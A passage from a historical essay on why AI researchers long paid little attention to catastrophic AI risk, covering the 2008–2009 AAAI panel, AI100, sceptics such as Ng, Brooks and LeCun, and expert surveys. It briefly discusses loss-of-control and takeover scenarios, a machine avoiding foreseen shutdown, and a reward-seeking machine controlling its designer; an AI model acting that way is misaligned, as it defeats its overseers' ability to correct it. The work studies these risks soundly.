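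Few such statements probably exist, because people rarely explain in print why they chose not to publish something. Public defences like the AI100 report are much easier to find, but they are weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely doubted the risk could have written the same words as someone worried about funding. Motives inferred by opponents, such as the tribalism Russell suggested and the motive he and Tegmark attributed to Atkinson, are even weaker evidence.

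The dates are a further problem for this explanation. Nearly all the evidence comes from 2014 or later, when famous people had already made the subject public and researchers could no longer stay silent. The public had fears about AI in 1984 too, but when Waldrop described them to a room full of researchers, the audience showed little interest. Researchers who feared a backlash would have paid more attention.

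### Industry money after 2012

As companies began to spend heavily on AI, researchers came to depend less on government funding. The nervous legislator Atkinson described had no say over research budgets at Google or Facebook, so the risk of losing public grants mattered less to researchers there.

Company money also created reasons to keep quiet. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. They may fear that any concession will lead to extra costs, a moratorium or a ban. He cites the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The analogy is imperfect, because nobody has shown that AI companies in those years were hiding what they knew about catastrophic risk. Yampolskiy's reasoning would also cast doubt on safety researchers, whose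 jobs depend on there being a danger.

Talk of AI's dangers may have attracted investors as well as frightened them. Musk was calling AI a demon while he helped to found OpenAI. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech* says the behaviour of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, is consistent with having exaggerated existential risk to get funding and later played it down. This is an opponent's guess about his motive, and no document supports it.

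Where researchers worked does not predict well what they said in public. Horvitz worked for Microsoft when he set up the AAAI panel, and Shane Legg kept talking about the risks of AGI after co-founding a company to build it. Thirteen of the seventeen people responsible for the AI100 sentence about superhuman robots worked at universities. Industry money probably made it easier for founders and senior scientists to speak, because they could set the terms, and harder for ordinary employees who thought the product should be regulated or delayed.

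## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 conclude?

In 2008 AAAI asked 25 researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, including whether people might lose control of it. Most of them doubted this. They advised the field to reassure the public, but asked for research on how to verify what complex systems will do and on what an "intelligence explosion" would be. The panel's two chairs published these conclusions in a short interim report in August 2009, with very little of the reasoning behind them.

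### What Horvitz asked for

Eric Horvitz commissioned the panel as AAAI president. He told The New York Times that a public statement was bound to come, given the technologists whose ideas reminded him of the Rapture and the people who feared intelligent machines. Grosz and Stone, who were both on the panel, wrote in 2018 that he had also intended "a largely field-internal reflection". These aims conflict somewhat, since a public statement needs a clear message and researchers talking among themselves can leave questions open.

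The panel's broad terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, covered what success in AI might look like and when it might come, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. The members were to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and look at economic, legal and ethical effects. They were also to consider whether the field needed research guidelines, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The document credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good and that of the singularity to Vernor Vinge.

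The field's main scientific society put loss of control on its agenda in writing six years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That makes a strict taboo unlikely. But the terms of reference also included addressing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", wording that described the worry as a feeling before anyone had looked into it.

### Who took part

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The other members included Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to arms; Milind Tambe, who had responded to it; Sebastian Thrun, known for the self-driving car Stanley; and Andrew Ng, who made his remark about overpopulation on Mars several years later.

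Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on artificial moral agents, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part, although AAAI had hosted a symposium on that subject in 2005. The panel also had no one from the Singularity Institute, and it didn't include Stuart Russell or Peter Norvig, whose textbook already listed the end of the human race among AI's risks. Although the panel set out to assess the case for worry, none of its members was known for making that case. Horvitz may have invited people who declined, and Russell, by his own account, hadn't made up his mind in 2009.

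The members began talking by phone and email in mid-2008, and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The New York Times dated the meeting 25 February, but AAAI gives 21–22 February, as does *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, an AAAI page on Horvitz's website. The earlier dates are almost certainly right, because Campbell (2009) wrote in the New Scientist article *Smart machines* that the group met for a weekend, and 25 February was a Wednesday. Nineteen of the 25 members appear in the group photograph, with Etzioni, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone among those missing.

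The panel first presented its findings at the IJCAI conference on 15 July. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman moderated the hour-long briefing, and six other members spoke. The press covered it later that month.

### The subgroup on loss of control

The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on "Pace, Concerns, Control", which dealt with catastrophic risk. According to a later account, he thought it inevitable that intelligent machines would design better versions of themselves. If he already believed this in 2009, he can't have found the basic idea absurd.

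Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent machines. McAllester's group advised telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", teaching them about AI's promise, and turning their attention to more practical, shorter-term problems.

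The interim report makes the worry look less serious than its history warrants. Horvitz and Selman described it as something lay people had expressed and science fiction had popularised, and the only writers they named were Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov. The panel had reviewed earlier work on the intelligence explosion, and its terms of reference named Good, but the report doesn't mention that Good, a statistician, had proposed the idea or that Wiener had warned in *Science* about controlling machines. Horvitz and Selman also grouped utopia and catastrophe as "radical" views that frighten people, although evidence against one needn't be evidence against the other.

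Despite the subgroup's scepticism, the panel agreed that better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable, to keep unexpected outcomes to a minimum. Verifying a system means showing that it will stay within stated limits in every situation it might encounter, including those that nobody has tested. Weld and Etzioni's planner did this on a small scale, but only because it had all the relevant information about its world. Verification is harder for a machine that encounters something its designers never thought of.

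In the memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that the panel had reviewed methods that could be seen as formal, modern versions of Asimov's laws. He thought that researchers could get much further with theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, and that progress would be relevant to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. Researchers could do this work without accepting any forecast about superintelligence, since surgical robots, for example, also need verification.

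Some of the panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. The phrase could cover a program that rewrites its own code within days, or an industry whose machines help design slightly better machines every few years. People would have far more time to notice and correct a mistake in the second case. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on the different kinds to clarify how likely each was and what risks it carried.

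Together, these two proposals make up a modest research programme on catastrophic risk. But Horvitz and Selman did not say who should carry it out or pay for it, and in the same passage they encouraged researchers to concentrate on other things.

### Malware, liability and machines that seem to care

Tambe's subgroup was called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" in the terms of reference, but by August its subject was "shorter-term challenges", and the interim report gives no dates for any advance. The group wanted AI that protects people's privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and smoother ways of passing control between a machine and a person.

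It also discussed criminals and hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman described future malware that might spend a long time learning about a person or an organisation and then act against them in secret. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built such malware, but they recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

The panel was therefore willing to recommend precautions against a danger that had not yet appeared, although it had better reasons to do so for malware than for superintelligence. Criminals were already writing viruses, and according to Campbell, most of the researchers thought they could build smarter ones themselves.

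David Waltz, one of the few people to have published a forecast of human-level AI in the 1970s or 1980s, chaired the third subgroup, on ethics and law. Its members asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused damage that nobody had foreseen, and considered systems that might choose medical treatments or targets for weapons. They also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had built something similar, a system that asked patients about their symptoms, and showed it to The New York Times. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that.

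### How far the comparison with 1975 went

Over 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers attended Paul Berg's 1975 meeting at Asilomar on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel, wrote that they chose the same site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but that they also had the symbolism in mind. Both meetings were about scientists' responsibility to society, and the chairs wanted their report to be as crisp and digestible as the biologists'.

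Horvitz and Selman wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had needed to act quickly because they had recently learned to modify genes, and they met soon after a moratorium on some of the research. But AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly found the pace somewhat disappointing. Any urgency in 2009 came from people outside the field. Horvitz and Selman mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

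In a later talk (*Intelligence Explosion*), Selman pointed out another difference between AI and the DNA experiments. The experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the population, and physical containment greatly reduced it. Containment would not work as well for AI, because the same techniques serve many purposes. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the face recognition and autonomous control that such drones depend on.

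The contrast explains well why the panel didn't call for a moratorium, since no one in 2009 could point to an AI experiment that needed stopping. It is a weaker reason for comfort, because that would depend on progress staying slow. Even a field with decades to prepare has to start preparing, though it can begin with basic research. The biologists left Asilomar with guidelines for their experiments. Horvitz and Selman proposed none, even though the terms of reference had asked whether guidelines would be useful.

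### The panel in the newspapers

The first press articles appeared before the interim report, so reporters relied on the IJCAI briefing and on interviews. They published several things that Horvitz and Selman left out of the report in August.

| Subject | Interim report | Press coverage, July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | No estimate | Possible in principle, all agreed; 20 to 1,000 years away (Campbell) |
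| Intelligence explosion | "Overall skepticism", with no reason given | Theoretically possible; most doubted it would come in the foreseeable future, because no current project could lead to self-improving systems (Campbell) |
| Jobs | Not discussed | Legitimate concern that machines would destroy a widening range of jobs (The New York Times) |
| Weapons | Choice of targets raised as an ethical and legal issue | Robots that kill autonomously already exist or soon will (The New York Times) |
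| Limits on research | None proposed | Under debate; some work might belong in a high-security laboratory (The New York Times) |

The New York Times headlined its article "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and opened with the debate over limits on research. It reported only further down that the scientists generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. Campbell also led with the risks, but ended by assuring readers that the internet was not about to become self-aware. The Week's *When robots outsmart us* summarised a post by a blogger, Ian Gray, who saw "some pretty scary scenarios brewing", among them corpse-eating military robots. The summary added, "No wonder the AAAI is worried."

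The panel had wanted to calm people down, and much of the coverage did the opposite. This gave some support to any member who already distrusted journalists on the subject. But the newspapers also published the most informative statement about the panel's beliefs, an estimate that human-level AI was 20 to 1,000 years away. That range means at least one specialist thought it might arrive by about 2029, which nobody could have guessed from the interim report.

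Tom Mitchell went into the meeting doubting Joy and Kurzweil, and The New York Times reported that it had changed his thinking. He had become more willing to speak out, especially about personal data, but he didn't say that he now found either man more convincing. When Campbell quoted him, he was talking about organised crime and smartphone viruses. At least in public, then, Mitchell came away more worried about the subjects of Tambe's group than about those of McAllester's.

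Dietterich, another member, told Campbell that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries". He said that much of AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task. When asked about an AI researcher's responsibility, Selman answered, "We're starting to think about it."

### The missing final report

The New York Times expected the panel's report by the end of 2009. In August of that year, Horvitz and Selman wrote that it "has not yet been issued". *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a reprint in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, kept that sentence unchanged. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and a link to the newspaper article. It also still refers to what the committee "will address in their report".

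The panel therefore very likely never published a final report. No member seems to have explained why. Horvitz came closest in his 2014 memo, where he wrote that many of the issues "would not be easy to address in a single setting".

### A verdict without its reasons

Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but they didn't include that rationale in the interim report. They also gave no probability or time period, so "low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, over the next decade or over all time. It is also odd that they called an intelligence explosion unlikely a few lines after reporting that some of the experts wanted a better definition of it.

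Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the reassurance itself. In an August 2010 op-ed, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, he quoted the panel's advice on outreach and grouped it with statements by Kurzweil and the technologist Jaron Lanier. The panel had presented Kurzweil as the leading example of a radical view, but Hibbard thought that both were soothing the public in the same way.

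Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, made the fullest criticism in a reply published with the 2012 reprint. He read the interim report as an expression of disappointment. In his view, researchers had waited a long time for a breakthrough and, without one, thought of AI as the narrow technology it then was. Arel argued that a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, probably with ideas from neuroscience, and gave "deep machine learning" as one promising approach. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask what would follow, including how long people would have before they could no longer control its development and whether anyone could keep it away from adversaries. He wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

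Arel picked the right technology, since 2012 was also the year deep learning began to win over the rest of the field. That doesn't make the panel unreasonable in 2009, and he was slightly unfair to it, because it had agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible. His point about disappointment is harder to answer. If the panel was comfortable mainly because progress had been slow for decades, that comfort should have ended when progress sped up.

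Vinge, whose ideas the panel had been asked to assess, gave a much friendlier reply. He agreed that people and machines needed better ways of working together, and called this and continued discussion of the subject the most important measures for a good outcome. He added that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons.

In the panel's defence, the document was only an interim summary, and the panel probably expected to give its arguments in the full report. Members did give one reason at IJCAI: no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. That was a fair observation about 2009. It supports doubts about the next several years but has little bearing on the longer term, which was the panel's subject.

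Two members, Dietterich and Horvitz, gave a more general reason in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra item in a planning problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If designing a more intelligent machine is like this, each generation of machines would gain less from its greater power than Good's argument suggests.

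This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion without limit, but a weaker one to superintelligence, because human brains face the same complexity limits and nothing in the theory puts those limits near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that machines might make "significant jumps in competencies" by redesigning themselves, and wrote that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility of an explosion in depth. Philosophers such as Chalmers and Bostrom had analysed the idea by then, but these two panel members evidently didn't think anyone had yet done the technical work some of their colleagues had asked for in 2009.

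They also recognised that people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. A machine with access to financial markets, large weapons systems or equipment for making biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This was a considerable improvement on the interim report, which had treated loss of control mainly as a matter for futurists and novelists.

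The panel's doubts about the danger appear to have been sincere. Selman recalled a general sentiment that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that members felt the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This agrees with what they said in 2009. Still, their view of who was giving the warnings probably made the warnings easier to dismiss.

### From the panel to AI100

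In early 2014 Horvitz proposed to Stanford University a study that would report on AI's effects every five years for at least a century. Stanford accepted in June, and the study, called AI100, started that December. Horvitz wrote that it grew out of the AAAI panel, and Grosz and Stone attributed it to the many positive responses the panel had received. Horvitz, Grosz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, four of the seven people on its first standing committee, had been panel members.

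Horvitz's founding memo listed eighteen topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether superintelligent machines might threaten humanity, how that could happen, and what research would help prevent it. In 2009 he and Selman had recommended telling people that such outcomes were unlikely. In the memo he left the question open, saying that studies might show the outcomes to be infeasible or find ways to make them less likely.

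The memo was still partly about managing fear. Horvitz wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and asked whether worry about losing control might slow or shut down important AI research. He also expected that the harm from delays in using helpful AI, in hospitals for example, would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced.

By then the panel's own members had begun to describe its findings differently. Grosz (2015) listed among the findings "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about dystopian and utopian futures, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for that year's IJCAI. The interim report had mentioned only shared scepticism and comfort. Her slides also gave deep learning as an example of a technical surprise that might cause a jump in capabilities. The panel may have discussed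 all this in 2009 and the chairs left it out, or Grosz may have been reading later events back into the findings. Without a final report or published minutes, it is hard to tell.

The 2015 open letter on AI, which called for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, cited the panel as an earlier project with the same motive. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* reproduces the passage. After the panel, a researcher who wanted to raise the subject at a conference could also point out that AAAI had already done so.

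The panel did more to open the discussion of catastrophic risk than to close it, but it did very little for research. Senior figures could now discuss the subject under their society's name, and Horvitz built a lasting institution, AI100, out of the panel. Yet the panel's published verdict also gave everyone else an authoritative reason to work on something more practical. The panel published no further work on the questions it had raised about an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers, Bostrom and others outside the field took them up. AI100 showed the same ambivalence. Its founding memo treated loss of control as an open question, and two years later its first study panel wrote that superhuman robots were probably impossible. In a 2017 *Science* article, excerpted by the Computing Community Consortium (2017), Horvitz was still calling for conversations to "bridge differences of opinion about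 the possibilities of superintelligence and malevolent AI".

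## Did researchers simply think the danger was remote?

Many researchers did think the danger was remote. Before 2017, most AI researchers who answered surveys expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, and thought other problems were more worth working on than its dangers. They had good reasons for both views. But the typical respondent to the largest survey still thought human-level AI had a 5% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Sincere doubt therefore explains why researchers put off the subject better than it explains why they hardly mentioned it.

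### Bengio's reasons for not worrying

The fullest account by a leading researcher comes from Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of 2023. By then he was alarmed, and he described the beliefs that had kept him calm for most of a career that began in 1986:

1. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them.
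2. Human-level AI was plausible, but "decades to centuries away".
3. Society would get large benefits from better AI well before it reached that level.
4. A machine so far in the future would probably work quite differently from existing ones, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for it.

The argument that nobody knew what kind of machine to make safe is the strongest, because it would hold even if the danger were large. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks and 32.5% chose methods that nobody yet knew. Anyone designing safeguards at the time would have had to guess which approach would succeed, and a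 wrong guess could waste years. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner, for example, checked the listed effects of each action, but a neural network has no such list.

But part of the problem doesn't depend on the machine's design. In 1960, Wiener had already asked how to give a machine the purpose people really want, and that question arises however the machine is built.

Bengio also admits that his feelings played a part. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the case for worrying, but he hadn't "fully digested what it meant emotionally". He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks this happened because people who have built a career on doing good find it painful to think they may be doing harm, and take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is close to the reaction Turing called "heads in the sand". Bengio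 believed what he said, but he had a motive not to examine it closely.

Bengio doesn't mention fearing ridicule or losing grants. A famous professor had little reason to fear either, so his case is weaker evidence about students and junior staff. He was also explaining an old mistake from memory, after he had changed his mind. But his account fits what David Krueger remembers of the Montreal laboratory, where Bengio argued openly and repeatedly that people who worried about AI risk were wrong.

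### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the case for waiting in early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined a colonised Mars, hundreds of years from now, where pollution was killing people and someone asked how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

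Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it. He also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, whereas the world already spends enormous sums on making AI more capable. He prefers to compare AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

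The asteroid example shows that a distant problem can need immediate work, but it is a weaker answer to Ng's complaint that he couldn't see what work to do. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's orbit and engineers would know roughly what they had to push, whereas nobody could describe human-level AI that concretely.

By then, however, researchers had some work they could do. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) referred readers to lists of technical and strategic studies that could begin at once. Its writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, but they wanted to start early because they thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. The AAAI panel had also asked for better ways to verify what complex systems will do.

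Ng didn't want to stop others from looking into it. Fortune (2016) reports him saying that he didn't object to committees, "but I don't want to be on it". He had already been on one, the AAAI panel. Even after Russell's reply, Ng's argument is still a reason for one engineer to do something else, but it is a poor reason for a field of thousands to leave the question to almost nobody.

### Brooks on centuries, magic and horses

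Rodney Brooks was more confident than Ng. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He suggested that the Roomba, the vacuum cleaner made by his former company, might be the most purposeful robot in the world. It has no concept of people and treats a human foot like any other obstacle. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

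In the same essay he cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and amateurs'. He concluded that everyone was guessing. But if nobody can say when human-level AI will come, Brooks can't know that it is centuries away. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) argues that critics such as Brooks were confusing how severe a risk is with how soon it might arrive.

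Brooks (2017) had a better argument, which was about method. When he debated the dangers of AGI, people kept telling him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He answered that if a technology is far enough from anything that exists, we don't know its limits, so claims about it can't be refuted, just like claims about magic. Scientists are right to distrust claims that can't be refuted, and this distrust probably explains much of why talk of superintelligence failed to persuade people who were used to running experiments. But the argument doesn't justify Brooks's calm, because not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to think it is safe.

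He also thought it was futile to seek a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, since large teams working for years couldn't prove that even a 1,000-line program was secure against hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. His doubts about proof still look reasonable, but horses never became smarter than people. If nobody can prove that a powerful machine is safe, that seems at least as good a reason to worry about it as to feel reassured.

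Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That was a fair observation at the time. Language models have since passed this test easily, so his observation is no longer reassuring.

His main objection to Russell's argument was that a machine able to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that it could understand the harm and still give it no weight, which refutes the claim that such a machine is impossible. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because engineers may find it easier to train a machine to do what people want if it understands what that is, though they could still fail.

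### LeCun on instincts

Yann LeCun was half right that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds one in. He was right to reject films that show machines as jealous or vengeful, since nothing in Russell's argument would make them so. But a machine that has a fixed objective and can foresee its own shutdown has a reason to avoid it, even if no one built in that instinct. Hardly any system of the mid-2010s met both conditions, so a researcher who judged by the machines in the laboratory would have seen nothing to contradict LeCun.

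Ng, Brooks and LeCun had at least thought about their answers, but Russell also collected arguments from articles and conferences that he considered hardly worth refuting. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, and so never will. The people who offered these arguments were probably sincere, but they can't have thought about the question for long.

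### What researchers told pollsters, 1972–2013

In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, and he published some of the results in *Nature*. According to Müller and Bostrom, the most common forecast was that machines would take more than 50 years to reach adult human intelligence. Michie also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming", though it is unclear how many people answered. Even so, a sizeable share of the early field seems to have thought the danger was both distant and real.

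In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, used wireless voting devices to ask the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never. This is good evidence that many researchers sincerely considered human-level AI remote, because they had no obvious reason to misreport their views in an electronic poll.

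Müller and Bostrom's own survey was the first of these to ask several groups the same questions about both timing and consequences. They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these might have linked the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to give the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Then they asked them to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

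| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Of which extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |

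Müller and Bostrom summarised the results as about a one-in-three chance that things would turn out badly. People at AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted gave 72 of the 170 replies, which strongly influenced that figure. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream. They gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, though a few very high answers can raise the average of a group of 29.

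Sceptics may also have ignored the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer it, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this, Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 people who hadn't replied and urged them to respond. Only three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but two answers are too few to prove much.

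### "Important, but not now"

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a larger survey. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so people with strong views about AI risk had no special reason to take part. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

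The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. But some respondents were asked a logically similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Bengio's "decades to centuries" describes the field's opinion rather well, since a change of wording moved the forecast from decades to more than a century. Researchers can sincerely hold such a belief without having thought much about it, and a third of those asked said they had thought little or very little about the timing of human-level AI.

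The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also quoted part of Russell's argument about highly advanced AI and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Thirty percent said the problem was unimportant or not real, 31% called it moderately important, and 39% called it important or among the most important in the field. They then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field. Sixty-three percent said less valuable, 28% equally valuable and about 8% more valuable.

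So most respondents agreed with Russell that there was a problem and with Ng that it could wait. Their answers are the best evidence that many researchers neglected catastrophic risk because they thought it was too early to address it. The answers fit less well with the idea that researchers thought the risk was imaginary.

### Etzioni's poll and what it left out

A few months later, Oren Etzioni used his poll of AAAI fellows to argue that experts weren't worried. In the poll, 67.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never arrive. AI Impacts records that the other 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years and nobody expected it sooner. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and grouped everyone who gave a later date with those who saw no threat.

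Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni's only survey question was about when superintelligence would arrive. A respondent who expected it in 30 years and feared it greatly would therefore have given the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years and wasn't concerned. They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that he could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

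Müller and Bostrom had asked about consequences. By Dafoe and Russell's count, more than half of their most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also point out that the two surveys roughly agree about timing, because more than half of the most-cited respondents thought human-level AI would not have even a 50% chance of arriving until more than 25 years later. Bostrom thought his respondents' dates were, if anything, too early.

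Etzioni replied in November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his main point was that scientists should judge the risk by data. That is a good principle, but he didn't explain how data about dates could show what people thought of the danger.

### When is a small chance negligible?

People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether to worry. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of human-level AI within 25 years, and a 15% chance that it goes badly if it comes. The chance of a disaster within 25 years is then

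0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

These figures are only an illustration, and the first is more sceptical than the typical answer in either survey. A researcher choosing a thesis topic might reasonably call 1.5% negligible, because the odds are about 66 to 1 against it happening in that time, but someone responsible for public safety might find it alarming. If "badly" meant the death of all eight billion people, a 1.5% chance would mean 120 million expected deaths.

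Counting only the next 25 years also leaves out most of the risk. If the same person thinks there is a 75% chance that human-level AI will arrive eventually, and that a late arrival will be no safer, the total chance of a disaster is 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%. A late arrival reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to make the machines safer.

Physicists had a similar disagreement in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had just heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. He realised that if they gave off more neutrons as they split, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible, and he wanted to keep the idea from the Germans. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility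 of a chain reaction, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down something that probably wouldn't happen, and to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Bengio uses the same example, and credits Allan Dafoe with the point that caution in scientific inquiry is different from caution in making decisions. A scientist should avoid claims the evidence doesn't yet support, but a person deciding what to do may need to act before the evidence is in. AI researchers trained in the first kind of caution could easily feel that declining to speculate about extinction was responsible.

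The physicists could settle their question quickly. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and a colleague saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. AI researchers had no such experiment, so Fermi's kind of caution could persist uncorrected for decades. People also retell the story with hindsight, because Szilard was right. A field that took precautions against every disaster someone gave a 10% chance would have little time for other work.

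### How to tell doubt from fear

A researcher who doubts the danger and one who fears for their reputation may both publish nothing about it. They should differ in other ways:

| | Sincere doubt | Fear for reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Much the same as public ones | More worried than public ones |
| Public statements | Sceptics give their reasons; the few who are worried say so | Sceptics speak freely; people who are worried keep quiet unless they are secure |
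| Changes of mind | Follow new evidence about what machines can do | Appear to follow respected colleagues who have spoken out |

Ng, Brooks and LeCun expressed their scepticism publicly, but their statements can't show which explanation is right, because sceptics had nothing to lose by speaking.

Researchers' private statements are better evidence than their public ones, and several suggest that they did doubt the danger. John McCarthy told the 1972 meeting at Lake Como that it was too early to speculate, and he had said much the same to Michie in private two months before. He thought human-level AI might take five years or five hundred. He foresaw that a machine trained to make its designer press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him, but he considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous.

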